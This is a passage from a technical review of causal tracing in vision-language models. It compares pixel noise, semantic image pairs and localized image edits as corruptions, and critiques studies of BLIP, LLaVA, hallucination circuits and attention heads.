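Adding noise or a mask changes only the states that the model computes afterwards. Noise on the pixels changes the encoder's states, the visual tokens and everything in the language model that depends on them, so patching can test all of these. Noise on the visual tokens leaves the encoder's states unchanged, so patching can't test the encoder.

| Alteration | Where it acts | What remains | What patching can test |
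|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on pixels | Before the encoder | Image size and token count, sometimes the overall colour | Encoder, projector and language model |
| Noise on visual tokens | After the encoder | A weakened copy of each token | Only the parts after the noise |
| Blank image | Before the encoder | Image size and token count | Encoder, projector and language model |
| Masked region | Before the encoder | The rest of the scene | The same parts, for whatever the region showed |

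Noise over a whole photograph can still leave something behind. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026), a study of multilingual VLMs, replaces every pixel with a random value that has the same mean and spread as the original image in each colour channel $c$:

$$I_{\text{noise}}^{(c)}(x,y) \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_c, \sigma_c^2)$$

This noise leaves no recognisable object but preserves the image's average colour. A photograph that is mostly red becomes noise with a red tint, which could still hint at the answer to a question about colour, so the paper does not assume that its noise removes every visual signal. A grey image gives no hint of the original colour, but any blank image has a colour of its own, and a model could reasonably answer "black" when given a black one.

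The stage at which noise is added matters more in newer models. Qwen3-VL uses DeepStack, which adds further image features over the first few layers of the language model. Noise on the visual tokens at the language model's input does not affect these later features, whereas noise on the pixels damages all the image features. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the noise has to be added to the encoder's output instead of at the language model's input.

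### Noise in BLIP

BLIP, a model from 2022, answers questions in three stages. An image encoder turns the picture into 577 patch embeddings. A question encoder combines these with the words of the question through cross-attention, and an answer decoder generates the answer from the result. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, put their noise between the first two stages. For each image they drew random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\nu$, and multiplied every patch embedding by it:

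$$E_i^* = \epsilon E_i, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \nu)$$

A factor close to 1 changes little, but at $\nu = 5$, the strength they chose, most factors are far from 1 and about 42% are negative. All the patches of an image share one draw, so this noise does not scramble the differences between patches as independent noise would.

The questions came from COCO-QA, a dataset of photographs and questions with one-word answers. BLIP answered 80% of the colour questions correctly, but only 26% of those about location and 3% of those about number. The number score was low partly because BLIP wrote digits where the dataset expected words. Palit's group therefore traced only colour questions, such as "What is the color of the animal?" They restored the output of a single layer at a single token each time, in both the question encoder and the decoder, and measured the normalised recovery in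 the probability of the right answer.

On average over 200 questions, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers had much effect, and it had this effect at every token. In the decoder, the last three layers mattered most. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process vision and language separately until the final layer, or that the final layers might override earlier ones that also contribute a little.

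BLIP's design suggests a third explanation. Every layer of the question encoder receives the image embeddings directly, and in the corrupted run these embeddings stay noisy. If a researcher restores a token's state at layer 5, the later layers mix noisy image information back into it, whereas a state restored at the last layer passes straight to the decoder. Patching would therefore show a larger effect at the last layer even if the model had used the image from the start. Palit's group proposed restoring the clean image embeddings at several points at once, which would help to test this explanation.

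They also varied the noise strength from 0.1 to 30. Average recovery fell as the noise grew, levelled off at very high strengths and was negative at a few values. They chose 5 to avoid noise so weak that any patch succeeds or so strong that none does. They did not explain why the curve was not smooth, but recovery is unstable when the noise is weak because the clean and noisy runs barely differ. Golovanevsky's group later studied BLIP using pairs of similar photographs instead of noise.

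### Changing the question and leaving the image alone

The LLaVA experiment that pointed to early layers corrupted the question and left the image unchanged. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) showed the model a photograph of the Space Needle and asked "Which city is this building located in?" For the corrupted run, they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the question no longer required the picture. They then restored the outputs of MLP and attention blocks and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

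In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effect, and restoring a single layer was enough to see an effect. When Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, answered text-only versions of the questions, the effect appeared in layers 4 to 7, and only if the researchers restored about five layers together. A VLM built on Phi-2, a smaller language model, also showed early effects. Basu and colleagues concluded that VLMs retrieve stored facts from earlier layers than text-only models do.

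Replacing words in the question makes the experiment likely to identify early layers as important, wherever the facts are stored. The visual tokens come before the question, so the replacement did not change them, and patching them could not have had any effect. The runs first diverge at the replaced words. Restoring an early state there can turn "Taj Mahal" back into a reference to the picture, and all the later layers can then use the intact image. The experiment therefore traces how the model handles the phrase that refers to the image, not how the image's content reaches the answer. The comparison with Vicuna has a related weakness, since the text questions name their subject while the visual ones only refer to it.

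Results within LLaVA also depended on which words changed. Some questions included a second condition in words, such as "in 2006" in "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006?" When Basu's group traced the written condition, they found effects in both early and middle layers, but only when they restored at least six layers together.

The disagreement between the BLIP and LLaVA results is not evidence that the two models store information at different depths, because the experiments altered different inputs. The BLIP experiment left the question intact and kept the image damaged to the end, while the LLaVA experiment did the reverse. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since the experiments also differed in model architecture, kind of question and which components were patched.

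Basu's group added noise to LLaVA's visual tokens and to the words that refer to the image. They found no effect from restoring MLP or attention outputs, even ten layers at a time, and attributed this to the number of damaged embeddings. LLaVA has 576 visual tokens, so a patch at one position leaves 575 of them noisy. The lack of effect may be due more to the size of the patch than to the use of noise.

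They supported their conclusion by editing the model. Changing the weights of one early MLP raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82 on about 450 questions that LLaVA had got wrong, and lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by 1.5%. Edits to middle and late layers had a smaller but still considerable effect, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

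### Following an object through the layers

Larger patches do recover an effect from noise in LLaVA. In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to the pixels of 500 photographs and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, both from 2023, whether a given object was in the picture. They restored whole groups of tokens rather than single positions: the visual tokens before, on and after the object, three groups of question words (one of them the object's name), and the final token. Each patch replaced one kind of component in one layer for one group.

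Restoring the full states of the visual tokens had the most effect in roughly the first ten layers, and restoring the final token's state did from about layer 18 onwards. Between those layers, the attention blocks at the final token were especially important. Similarly, the MLPs mattered first at the object's visual tokens, then at the word for the object, and then at the final token.

Noise alone therefore does not produce the late-layer pattern seen in BLIP. LLaVA receives the image only once, before its first layer, so no later layer reintroduces the noisy image after a patch. This fits the architectural explanation of the BLIP result.

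Li and colleagues also ran a test without noise. They took the attention and MLP outputs at the final token from the layers with the highest recovery and added them again in later layers while the model answered questions about ordinary photographs. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.2% on the adversarial part of POPE, a benchmark that asks about objects, including plausible ones that are absent from the scene. Accuracy was 78.5% when they restricted the method to the first ten layers and 80.4% when they restricted it to the last ten. The middle layers they had identified using noise were therefore useful on clean images too.

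The tracing used only questions about objects that were present in the image, so the right answer was always "yes", and the only score was the probability of "yes". A state that made the model more likely to answer "yes" regardless of the image would therefore have counted as recovering the object.

### Objects that are not there

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (May 2026) used questions where "yes" is wrong and tested more recent models, namely Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and two sizes of InternVL3. For each of 1,000 POPE questions per model, the researchers added noise to the visual tokens, restored one attention or MLP block at a time, and measured the change in the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. They then compared the questions the model had answered correctly with those on which it had hallucinated the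 object.

In each model, between 26 and 48 blocks had clearly different effects on correct and hallucinated answers. The researchers labelled a block "grounding" if its effect was larger on correct answers and "hallucination" if it was larger on hallucinated ones. Grounding blocks were mostly in the middle and late layers, while hallucination blocks were concentrated in early layers and at the two ends of the network. This broad pattern recurred across the models, but the layer-by-layer profiles of any two models correlated weakly, at 0.33 or less in absolute value.

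In every model, restoring a grounding block raised the average score for the right answer when the model had originally answered correctly, and lowered it when the model had hallucinated. The paper takes this reversal to mean that the grounding blocks have come to carry an answer that the model did not get from the image. The reversal could also arise because patching moves the corrupted run towards whatever the clean run answered, which was wrong on hallucinated questions. Any block that passes on the model's answer, right or wrong, would show the same pattern. The choice of blocks also favours the reversal, because the researchers labelled blocks as grounding for having larger effects on correct answers.

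A stronger result came from unaltered images, where scaling down the outputs of hallucination blocks to a quarter or a half reduced hallucinations by 40% in LLaVA-1.6 and by up to 76% in Llama 3.2 Vision, and lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Suppressing all 30 of LLaVA-1.6's hallucination blocks, however, lowered its accuracy by nine points, while suppressing only the ten strongest did not lower it. The researchers also scaled down randomly chosen blocks in three models, and hallucinations became slightly more common on average. Switching off the grounding blocks reduced accuracy to chance in all five models.

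The blocks found using noise thus also matter on ordinary images, but it is less clear how general their role is. The same suppression reduced errors about relations between objects by 36 to 47% in three models, but errors about attributes in only two.

### How much noise is enough

The hallucination study, which used enough noise to bring accuracy down to chance, set it at three times the standard deviation of the image's own visual tokens. *Where Hallucinations Live* instead chose the noise by how far it turned the tokens. For each model, its authors looked for the strength at which the clean and noisy versions of a token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. For a token vector $v$ and noise $n$, which in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to $v$,

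$$\cos(v, v+n) \approx \frac{|v|}{\sqrt{|v|^2 + |n|^2}}$$

A similarity of 0.5 therefore means the noise is about 1.7 times as long as the token. Noise at three standard deviations is about three times as long as the token if the token's values average close to zero, which gives a similarity of about 0.32. The two studies therefore used noise of rather different strengths.

A fixed noise strength would not work across models because the sizes of their visual tokens differ so much. Getting similarities near 0.5 required a standard deviation of 0.0063 in Chameleon, 0.5 in LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, and 10 in GILL. The calibration was approximate, with similarities ranging from 0.39 to 0.66. It also used only the tokens, so it did not guarantee that each model lost the same amount of usable information. Checking accuracy confirms a loss but can't show whether weaker noise would have been enough.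 Li and colleagues describe their noise as "controlled" but don't give its strength, so their experiment is hard to repeat exactly.

The size of a change to the input can also be a poor guide to its effect. *Where Hallucinations Live* compared four corruptions in VILA-U and Chameleon, which convert image patches into entries from a fixed codebook. Shuffling the visual tokens changed the input most, but the clean and corrupted runs barely diverged, evidently because the early layers pool the tokens' content without regard to order. Setting half of the tokens to zero had a larger effect than adding noise. In Chameleon, the peak divergence in the early layers was 0.64 at layer 7 with noise and 2.25 at layer 1 with zeroing. A researcher looking for the layer where the image first matters would therefore have chosen a different layer depending on the corruption. However, divergence measures only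 how far the states differ, not whether restoring them changes the answer.

In models with a codebook, adding noise to a token's embedding may give the corrupted run the wrong visual information rather than none. In VILA-U and Chameleon, the noisy embedding was always closer to the codebook entry of another example than to its own.

### Inside the vision encoder

To trace the encoder, researchers have to damage the picture before it reaches the encoder. In *Where To Look*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) did this with CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image. They added noise to the picture, restored one token at one layer, and measured how much of the lost score came back. They then checked whether the tokens with large effects were on the object the text described, such as "the lady with the blue shirt".

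Across 100 examples, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the object's bounding box was only 0.062. In six larger VLMs, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09, whether the researchers corrupted the image with diffusion noise or blur. The size of the effects, however, differed between the two corruptions. In LLaVA-1.5, the largest effect of a single token averaged 0.95 with diffusion noise and 0.64 with blur. In a Qwen 2.5 model, it was 0.54 with noise and 0.80 with blur. Some of this difference may be chance, because the noise results varied considerably from run to run.

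The overlap measure makes individual examples look worse than they are. Kumar S and colleagues used intersection over union, the area that the patch and the box share divided by the area they cover together. For a patch entirely inside the box, this is simply the patch's area divided by the box's area:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of patch}}{\text{area of box}}$$

If the box is as large as 20 patches, a single patch can score at most 0.05. The paper presents a token with an effect of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as an example of poor alignment, but that patch could lie wholly inside the target. The low correlations are more convincing, because patches inside a box still score higher than patches outside it. Several influential tokens also had no overlap at all. These results agree with the earlier finding by Tartaglini's group that information about an object spreads across the encoder's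 tokens.

### Masking a person or neutralising a word

Removal can also be selective. Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, studied gender bias in GLIP, a model that draws boxes around objects named in a text prompt. GLIP more often reported pets and furniture that were not there when the photograph showed a woman, and vehicles when it showed a man. The researchers added up these differences in false positive rate (FPR) over all types of object:

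$$\text{bias} = \sum_{\text{object}} \left| \text{FPR}(\text{object, male}) - \text{FPR}(\text{object, female}) \right|$$

They removed gender in two ways, by masking the person's pixels and by replacing "man" or "woman" in the prompt with "person".

| Dataset | Original bias | Person masked | "Person" in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 1.434 | 0.967 (−33%) | 1.212 (−15%) |
| PASCAL-SENTENCE | 0.763 | 0.664 (−13%) | 0.720 (−6%) |

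Some of the bias score is sampling noise, since absolute differences never cancel out. When Weng and colleagues randomly split photographs of people of the same gender, they still got scores of about 0.3 on MSCOCO and nearly 0.4 on PASCAL-SENTENCE. Noise could therefore account for a large part of the original PASCAL-SENTENCE score of 0.763.

To find where the bias arises, they ran the model on the original input but replaced the states of attention heads with those from the altered run, which is called noising in patching. Replacing only the states of the image encoder's heads reproduced about 53% of the effect of masking the person. Altering the image and text sides together reduced the bias more than altering either alone, but by less than the sum of the two separate reductions.

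The paper concludes that images contribute more to the bias than text, but its image intervention might have the larger effect simply because it removes more. Replacing "woman" with "person" removes little besides gender, while masking the person also removes clothing, posture and anything else the pixels showed. A narrower change, which averaged the image's features with those of a face of the other gender, reduced the bias by 22% on MSCOCO, compared with 8% for a similar averaging of gendered words. This is better evidence for the paper's conclusion, although averaging in a different face also changes more than gender.

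### When removal is the better choice

Removal takes little effort, can be automated, and needs no paired data. It works on any photograph, including those that would be hard to match with an alternative, and the same procedure works on models with very different designs. It is also the broadest test of whether a model uses the image at all. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 85.1% of questions about spatial relations in natural photographs with the image and 26.4% without it, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

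Adding noise to the whole image makes negative results more informative. The noise changes nearly every state that depends on the image, so a patch that has no effect probably still introduced different visual information. However, the patch may be too small, or a second component may also need to be restored.

Positive results are less specific. The states that restored BLIP's answers could have carried an animal's colour, its presence or its position, so the experiment did not show which states carried colour.

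The lack of an alternative answer causes other problems. If a photograph shows no dog, "no" is the right answer for both the photograph and the noise, so noise can't distinguish a model that detected no dog from one that couldn't detect anything. The model may also give an answer the researcher did not anticipate. When the *Pathways* study gave Qwen3-VL-4B random pixels and restored its text states from pictures with a shape at the top, bottom, left or right, the correct position always scored highest of the four. But the correct answer's probability recovered by only 0.08, because the model put most of its probability on words outside the list, such as "center".

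## Replacing the image with one that differs in a single concept

Unlike noise or a blank image, a second photograph can supply an alternative answer. Suppose the clean image shows a child crossing a street and the corrupted one shows a woman doing the same. "Child" is right for the first and "lady" for the second, so a patch that carries the relevant information should move the model from one word to the other. Golovanevsky and colleagues call two such photographs a semantic image pair. The images should differ in one concept and share the rest of their meaning, like two sentences that differ in one word. This is a looser requirement than for a minimal pair because the pixels may differ everywhere, although an early version of the paper called them "semantic minimal pairs".

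### What a second answer adds

*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) requires that the clean and corrupted inputs lead the model to different answers, so that the logit difference is well defined. Researchers can calculate a logit difference with noise too, but they have to choose the second answer themselves. When Zhang and Nanda tested noise on text, they took the wrong answer from the prompt with the replaced word, because the noisy prompt had none of its own. Nothing in a noisy input favours that answer, so the corrupted run may not move towards it at all.

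With a semantic image pair, the researcher can check whether the model's answer changes to the one expected for the second image. If it does, the model registered the change, and the gap between the two runs is wide enough to keep the recovery ratio stable. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi et al., 2026) compares noise with meaningful images on a task where a model judges whether a request is safe given a picture, such as crossing a road when the traffic light is red. In 66 cases across three models, the safe and unsafe images both led to the right verdicts. Adding noise to the visual tokens of the unsafe image changed the verdict to "safe" in only 28 of them. The comparison favours the image pairs because the researchers kept only cases where the pair worked, but it shows how often noise fails to produce the opposite answer.

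Photographs that differ in a single concept are harder to get than noise. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) lists three options: blocking parts of the scene, editing the image without leaving visible artefacts, and collecting natural images that look alike but differ in meaning. Golovanevsky's group used the third option, drawing on existing datasets.

### How NOTICE works

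The NOTICE method alters either the image or the question, then patches states from the clean run into the corrupted one. It has been applied to BLIP and LLaVA-1.5 on three datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Concept that changes | BLIP accuracy | LLaVA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | Photographs labelled with a subject, verb and object | One of the three | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | Objects in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings | Colour, shape or texture | 44.6% | 67.8% |
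| Facial Expressions | Grey images of faces, 48 by 48 pixels | Emotion | 66.1% | 79.3% |

SVO-Probes already includes counterparts for each image. For the other two datasets, the researchers chose them by hand. They grouped near-synonyms such as "huge" and "large" so that the wrong option would not also fit the image, then paired each state with another of the same kind (a texture with a texture, for example). They sorted the emotions into positive, negative and neutral, and paired each with one from a different group.

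Every question offered two options, one for each image in the pair. For each task, the researchers selected 500 questions that BLIP answered correctly. The correct option came first in half of them, so that a preference for the first or second option would not distort the results.

BLIP's accuracy on SVO-Probes is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The scoring required an exact match, so some answers were probably marked wrong only because of their capitalization or verb endings. This rule also affected which questions were available for patching. BLIP got only 7.7% of the verb questions right, and it never correctly identified a disgusted or fearful face, so the experiments on faces cover five of the dataset's seven emotions.

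To corrupt the text, Golovanevsky's group replaced both options with wrong words from another question. The picture of the child crossing the street might then come with a choice between "dog" and "horse". Unlike the image swap, this leaves no right answer among the options.

In BLIP, they restored the output of one block at a time (self-attention, cross-attention or MLP) at a single question token and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They then restored single cross-attention heads and measured the change in the logit difference between the two options.

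### Do image pairs give a more reliable picture than noise?

On BLIP, the kind of corruption changed which layers appeared to matter. MLP effects stood out only at the end of the question encoder with noise, as in the earlier BLIP study by Palit's group, but in the middle layers with image pairs. Cross-attention had its strongest effects in later layers with noise, but most often at layer 3 with image pairs.

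The researchers also made corrupted images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by masking the subject, verb or object in the clean photograph and repainting the masked area. Results with these images also pointed to the middle MLP layers. The edits varied in quality, and they most resembled the dataset's counterpart images when the description used simple words, such as "grass" instead of "meadow".

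Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that image pairs are the more reliable method. Two of their reasons are that the patterns resemble those from text corruption and that Meng's group had found middle MLP layers to be important in GPT-2. Neither reason shows which layers BLIP uses.

The argument from GPT-2 is the weaker of the two. Meng's group obtained that result by adding noise, the method NOTICE is meant to improve on, and replacing words barely reproduced it. GPT-2 was also tested on completing facts from memory, whereas BLIP, which has a different architecture, was tested on choosing between two descriptions of a picture.

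Agreement with text corruption is stronger evidence, because it is a second measurement on the same model. But there is no general reason to expect the two to agree, since a block that handles only visual information should respond to changes in the image and not to changes in the options. If both corruptions highlight the same blocks, the model may combine the two inputs there, or those blocks may have a large effect on almost any task. The resemblance is also a judgement about heat maps, which are described in terms of horizontal and vertical regions.

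Text models offer a better test because the results can be checked against a known circuit. Zhang and Nanda compared the heads found using noise and word replacement with the circuit already mapped in GPT-2 small, and all the heads belonged to it. BLIP had no mapped circuit, so the BLIP experiment shows that noise and image pairs give different results, but not which results are right.

In the BLIP noise experiment, patching had an effect only in the last layers. The question encoder's repeated access to the corrupted image, which could hide the effect of early patches, is not enough to explain this. The encoder has the same access when the corrupted input is another photograph, yet patching then had an effect in the middle layers. Heavy noise may disturb the later layers so much that they can no longer use a restored state, while an ordinary photograph leaves them working normally.

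### Comparing the influence of image and text

On two of the datasets, SVO-Probes and MIT-States, restoring a head in BLIP after image corruption changed the logit difference by a reported maximum of 20%, compared with about 6% after text corruption. Golovanevsky and colleagues suggest that BLIP may rely more on images than on text, contrary to the findings of several earlier studies of vision-language models.

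This conclusion is doubtful because the two corruptions create gaps of different sizes, and NOTICE scores each head by the raw change from the corrupted run to the patched one. In an invented example, the clean logit difference is 4. The second photograph makes the other option correct, which might lower the difference to −4. Replacing both options leaves a text that mentions neither word, which might lower it to about 0. A head that closes a tenth of the gap in both cases would then score 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Dividing by the full gap would remove this problem, but the comparison would still depend on how drastic each alteration was.

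### The universal heads

The researchers counted a head among BLIP's 144 cross-attention heads as important if its average effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads, a rule they took from Zhang and Nanda. They applied the rule separately to each dataset and each kind of corruption. Three heads qualified in every dataset under at least one corruption, and the researchers call these heads universal.

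| Head | Corruption under which it qualified | Function assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 11 | Text only, in all three datasets | Reducing attention to outlier patches |
| Layer 3, head 0 | Image and text, in all three datasets | Linking a word to the matching part of the image |
| Layer 5, head 3 | Image only in SVO-Probes, both in the other two | Directing attention away from the named object |

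"Universal" is too broad a term for a head that never qualified when the image changed. Still, the datasets share far more heads than chance would predict. The rule selected seven heads for SVO-Probes, seven for MIT-States and five for the faces, and three heads were on all three lists. If the lists had been drawn at random from the 144 heads, the expected number common to all three would be about 0.01.

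The meaning of the overlap is less certain. A cutoff based on standard deviations compares heads with each other, so it will usually select a few even if all the effects are small. A head that adds a large vector to the residual stream regardless of the task could also pass the cutoff every time without doing anything specific to vision.

The researchers inferred the functions of these heads from their attention maps. In BLIP, a few patches with no obvious content, which the researchers call outliers, often attract very high attention. Head 0 in layer 3 gave little attention to the outliers and attended to the patches that showed the object a word referred to. Given the name of an emotion, it attended to the mouth. Head 3 in layer 5 attended away from the named object and towards the outliers, but on faces it attended away from the outliers. Head 11 in layer 0 spread its attention evenly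 over the patches that were not outliers.

So patching supports the claim that these heads affect the answer, but the claim about what they do rests on the maps, which are weaker evidence. The difference is clearest for head 11 in layer 0. Its supposed function is to filter out uninformative image patches, but that doesn't explain why restoring its output helped bring back the original answer when the options had changed and the image had not. The head may carry information about the word itself, since the word determines which parts of the image the head attends to.

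### Self-attention in LLaVA

LLaVA has no cross-attention layers, so Golovanevsky's group patched its self-attention heads. Restoring them at the position of the correct option, which had worked well in BLIP, changed the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average, and no head was universal. When they instead restored heads at the end-of-prompt marker that opens the model's turn, the largest average effect rose to 0.4. They found universal heads there (six by the appendix's count), and the important heads were concentrated in layers 14 to 18.

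The two positions differ partly because the models produce answers differently. BLIP's decoder can read the states of all the question's tokens, including the options, whereas LLaVA answers from the final token alone. A strong effect at the end of the prompt is therefore expected in LLaVA for almost any question, and it doesn't mean that the marker has a special role in storing images. The layers are more informative, and they fit the noise experiment by Li's group, which also found attention at the final token especially important in LLaVA-1.5's middle layers. The two corruptions that gave conflicting results on BLIP thus point to a similar part of LLaVA, though the studies used different questions and patched units of different sizes.

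Golovanevsky and colleagues also report, based on attention maps, that LLaVA's universal heads mainly reduce attention to outliers and, unlike BLIP's cross-attention, don't link words to the matching parts of the image. This may be true of the heads and positions they examined, but it isn't true of LLaVA's self-attention in general.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B that consistently attend to the object a phrase describes. They kept heads that gave much of their attention to the image, then looked for those whose attention formed compact clusters. The two best were heads 24 and 13 in layer 14, within the range of layers where NOTICE found its important heads. Boxes drawn from the attention maps of three heads scored 86.5 on the validation set of RefCOCO, a benchmark for locating described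 objects, compared with 87.0 for Shikra-7B, a model trained to output boxes.

This is strong evidence that the maps contain the object's location, but not that the model uses these heads to answer questions. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) points out that the work did not test the heads' causal effect.

Such tests can fail. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how strongly they attended to the part of an image that a query referred to. They then blocked the top 100 heads from attending to the image while the model answered multiple-choice questions about other photographs. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

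Whether the heads proved necessary depended on where Kadir and Sonntag measured attention when ranking them. Heads ranked by attention from the words of a query such as "Find the truck." were necessary. Blocking them lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more when the photograph showed the queried object than when it showed something unrelated, a contrast adapted from NOTICE. In each of two versions of this ranking, blocking the chosen heads had a larger effect than blocking any of 250 random sets. When heads were ranked by attention from the last token of the prompt, no chosen set had a larger effect than its random controls. Kang's group also measured attention from the last text token, but in other models and with a different selection rule, so it is unknown whether their heads would pass this test.

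### Differences that nobody asked for

The main objection to semantic image pairs is that the two photographs differ in more than the intended concept. Golovanevsky and colleagues describe an ideal pair in which a cat's fur changes from smooth to rough while its posture, colour and background stay the same, but their own datasets don't meet that standard.

In *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021) built SVO-Probes by searching the web separately for each combination of subject, verb and object. Annotators checked that all three were visible in each image, and later that the sentence for one image did not describe the other image in the pair. Hendricks and Nematzadeh did not match the paired images for background, pose or lighting. In some pairs the changed concept is the background, as when one image shows a girl lying on grass and the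 other shows a girl lying on a beach. Almost every patch may differ between the two images in such a pair.

A more basic problem with MIT-States is that many of its labels are wrong. They came from an early image search engine that relied on the text around each picture. *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition* (2020) had people check the labels, estimated that about 70% were wrong, and judged the dataset too noisy for evaluating combinations of nouns and attributes. *WARM-CAT* (2026) repeats that estimate and offers a cleaned version. Keeping only questions that BLIP answered correctly should remove many images with wrong labels, but it does not check the label of the counterpart. If the counterpart doesn't show the concept it is supposed to, the corrupted run has no clear second answer, and replacing the image loses its main advantage over adding noise.

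The face images are closely cropped and have little background, but a happy face and a sad one can still belong to different people, with different ages and head positions.

Golovanevsky's group reply that vision encoders tolerate variation of this kind, and cite a study of image classifiers, *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023). The study applied the model's final classification step directly to the image tokens and measured the share that pointed to the correct class. For tokens on the object, the share fell from 71.91% to 44.70% when the researchers removed the tokens showing the surroundings. For tokens showing the surroundings, it fell from 56.24% to 38.68% when they removed the tokens on the object.

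These figures do little to support the reply. They suggest that the encoder uses an object's surroundings to recognise it, and that it associates certain surroundings with certain classes. The study also covered only models trained for classification, and this experiment used just one of them.

Even an encoder that recognises a child in front of any background may still pass the background on to the language model. A patch then transfers both the child and the background, which is a problem if the background affects the score for "child" against "lady". Differences unrelated to the concept should largely cancel out over 500 pairs, since they would push the score up as often as down, but differences that tend to accompany the concept would not. If the children in the dataset are often near schools and the women often near shops, a head that responds to the street scene could look like one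 that recognises people.

VLMs appear to learn such associations. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that these models can rely on the background when the object is absent or unclear. But this reliance is hard to measure. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined a benchmark that uses CLIP's lower accuracy on some animal photographs as evidence that unusual backgrounds mislead it, and found that most of the errors were confusions between similar categories.

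A direct test would use pairs of photographs that show the same concept against different backgrounds. Both images call for the same answer, so any change in the logit difference after patching must come from something other than the concept. Heads that also had large effects on these pairs would be suspect. The Stable Diffusion edits keep most of the background fixed. Since they also highlighted the middle MLP layers, background differences are unlikely to explain that broad pattern, but this provides little evidence about individual heads.

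Newer models also give similar results with matched and unmatched photographs, at least on a coarse measure. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues looked for the first layer at which restoring the final token recovers, on average, more than half of the gap. They compared pairs of photographs that were identical outside one edited region with pairs from MSSBench, a safety benchmark whose paired photographs are not edits of each other.

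| Model | Layers | Edited pairs | Unmatched photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 44 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 30 | 19 | 16 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 52 | 29 | 28 |

The two differed by more than one layer only in Gemma-4. However, this measure may not be very sensitive to what the images show. In the first three models, the answer to a simple question about what was visible in the edited pairs reached the final token within two layers of the safety verdict. The agreement therefore suggests that unmatched photographs are good enough for finding when an answer reaches the final token, but it does not show that they isolate the intended concept.

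The unmatched photographs also limited where the researchers could patch. The text after the image was the same in both runs, so its positions lined up, but a visual token that covered a road in one picture might cover a person in the other. NOTICE avoided this problem in BLIP by patching the question's tokens. Tracing a concept from its own area of the image requires two pictures that match everywhere else, so *V-SEAM* (2025) and later studies edit a single image instead of pairing two separate photographs.

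## Editing one object, attribute or region and leaving the rest intact

If a researcher repaints a single object in a photograph, the rest of the picture stays the same, and patching can target the repainted area. The results are easier to interpret than those from two separate photographs, provided the edit changed only what it was meant to. *V-SEAM* used such edits at scale and checked them by eye. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues made only 60 edited pairs, but the two images in each pair have exactly the same pixels outside the edit.

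### From a question to an edited photograph

For *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang selected 12,647 yes/no questions from GQA, a large dataset of photographs with questions and labelled objects. Each question concerns one property: 2,800 are about attributes (colour or material), 4,902 about objects (animals, vehicles and indoor items) and 4,945 about relations (positions or actions). GPT-4o, guided by ten handwritten examples, then changed one element of each question, for example turning "Is the chair made of wood?" into "Is the chair made of metal?" The researchers removed fewer than 1% of the rewritten questions, such as those that treated "bright" as a colour.

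The rewritten question served as the editing instruction. The segmentation model SAM outlined the object, and the image editor PowerPaint repainted that area. The researchers inspected the edited images and rejected about 10% because the edit had failed or had changed something outside the target.

The procedure is less clear for questions whose answer is "no". In one handwritten example, the shirt is black and the question "Is the shirt blue?" is rewritten as "Is the shirt black?" Used as an editing instruction, the rewritten question would leave the shirt unchanged. In a finished example, however, the model's answer to "Is the shirt blue?" changes from "no" to "yes", so the editor presumably made the shirt blue.

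For patching, the researchers kept only cases where the model answered correctly for the original image and gave the opposite answer for the edited one. This gave each pair two definite answers, but it also excluded every case in which the model missed the edit.

### How local is a local edit?

Image editors often change more than they should. When Golovanevsky and colleagues repainted parts of photographs with Stable Diffusion, some of the people in the results had extra fingers. Wang's group checked their edits by comparing CLIP's overall representation of each image before and after editing. For colour questions, the average cosine similarity was 0.92 with their edits, 0.69 when a diffusion model redrew the whole image and 0.60 with masking. With Gaussian noise, it fell from 0.88 to 0.34 as the noise increased. For questions about actions, which often need a larger change to the scene,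 the similarity with their edits was 0.85.

These figures show that the edits changed the encoder's summary of the image less than the alternatives did at the strengths tested. They are weak evidence that the edits are local, because a small stray change in the background would barely lower the similarity, and faint enough noise would also score close to 1.

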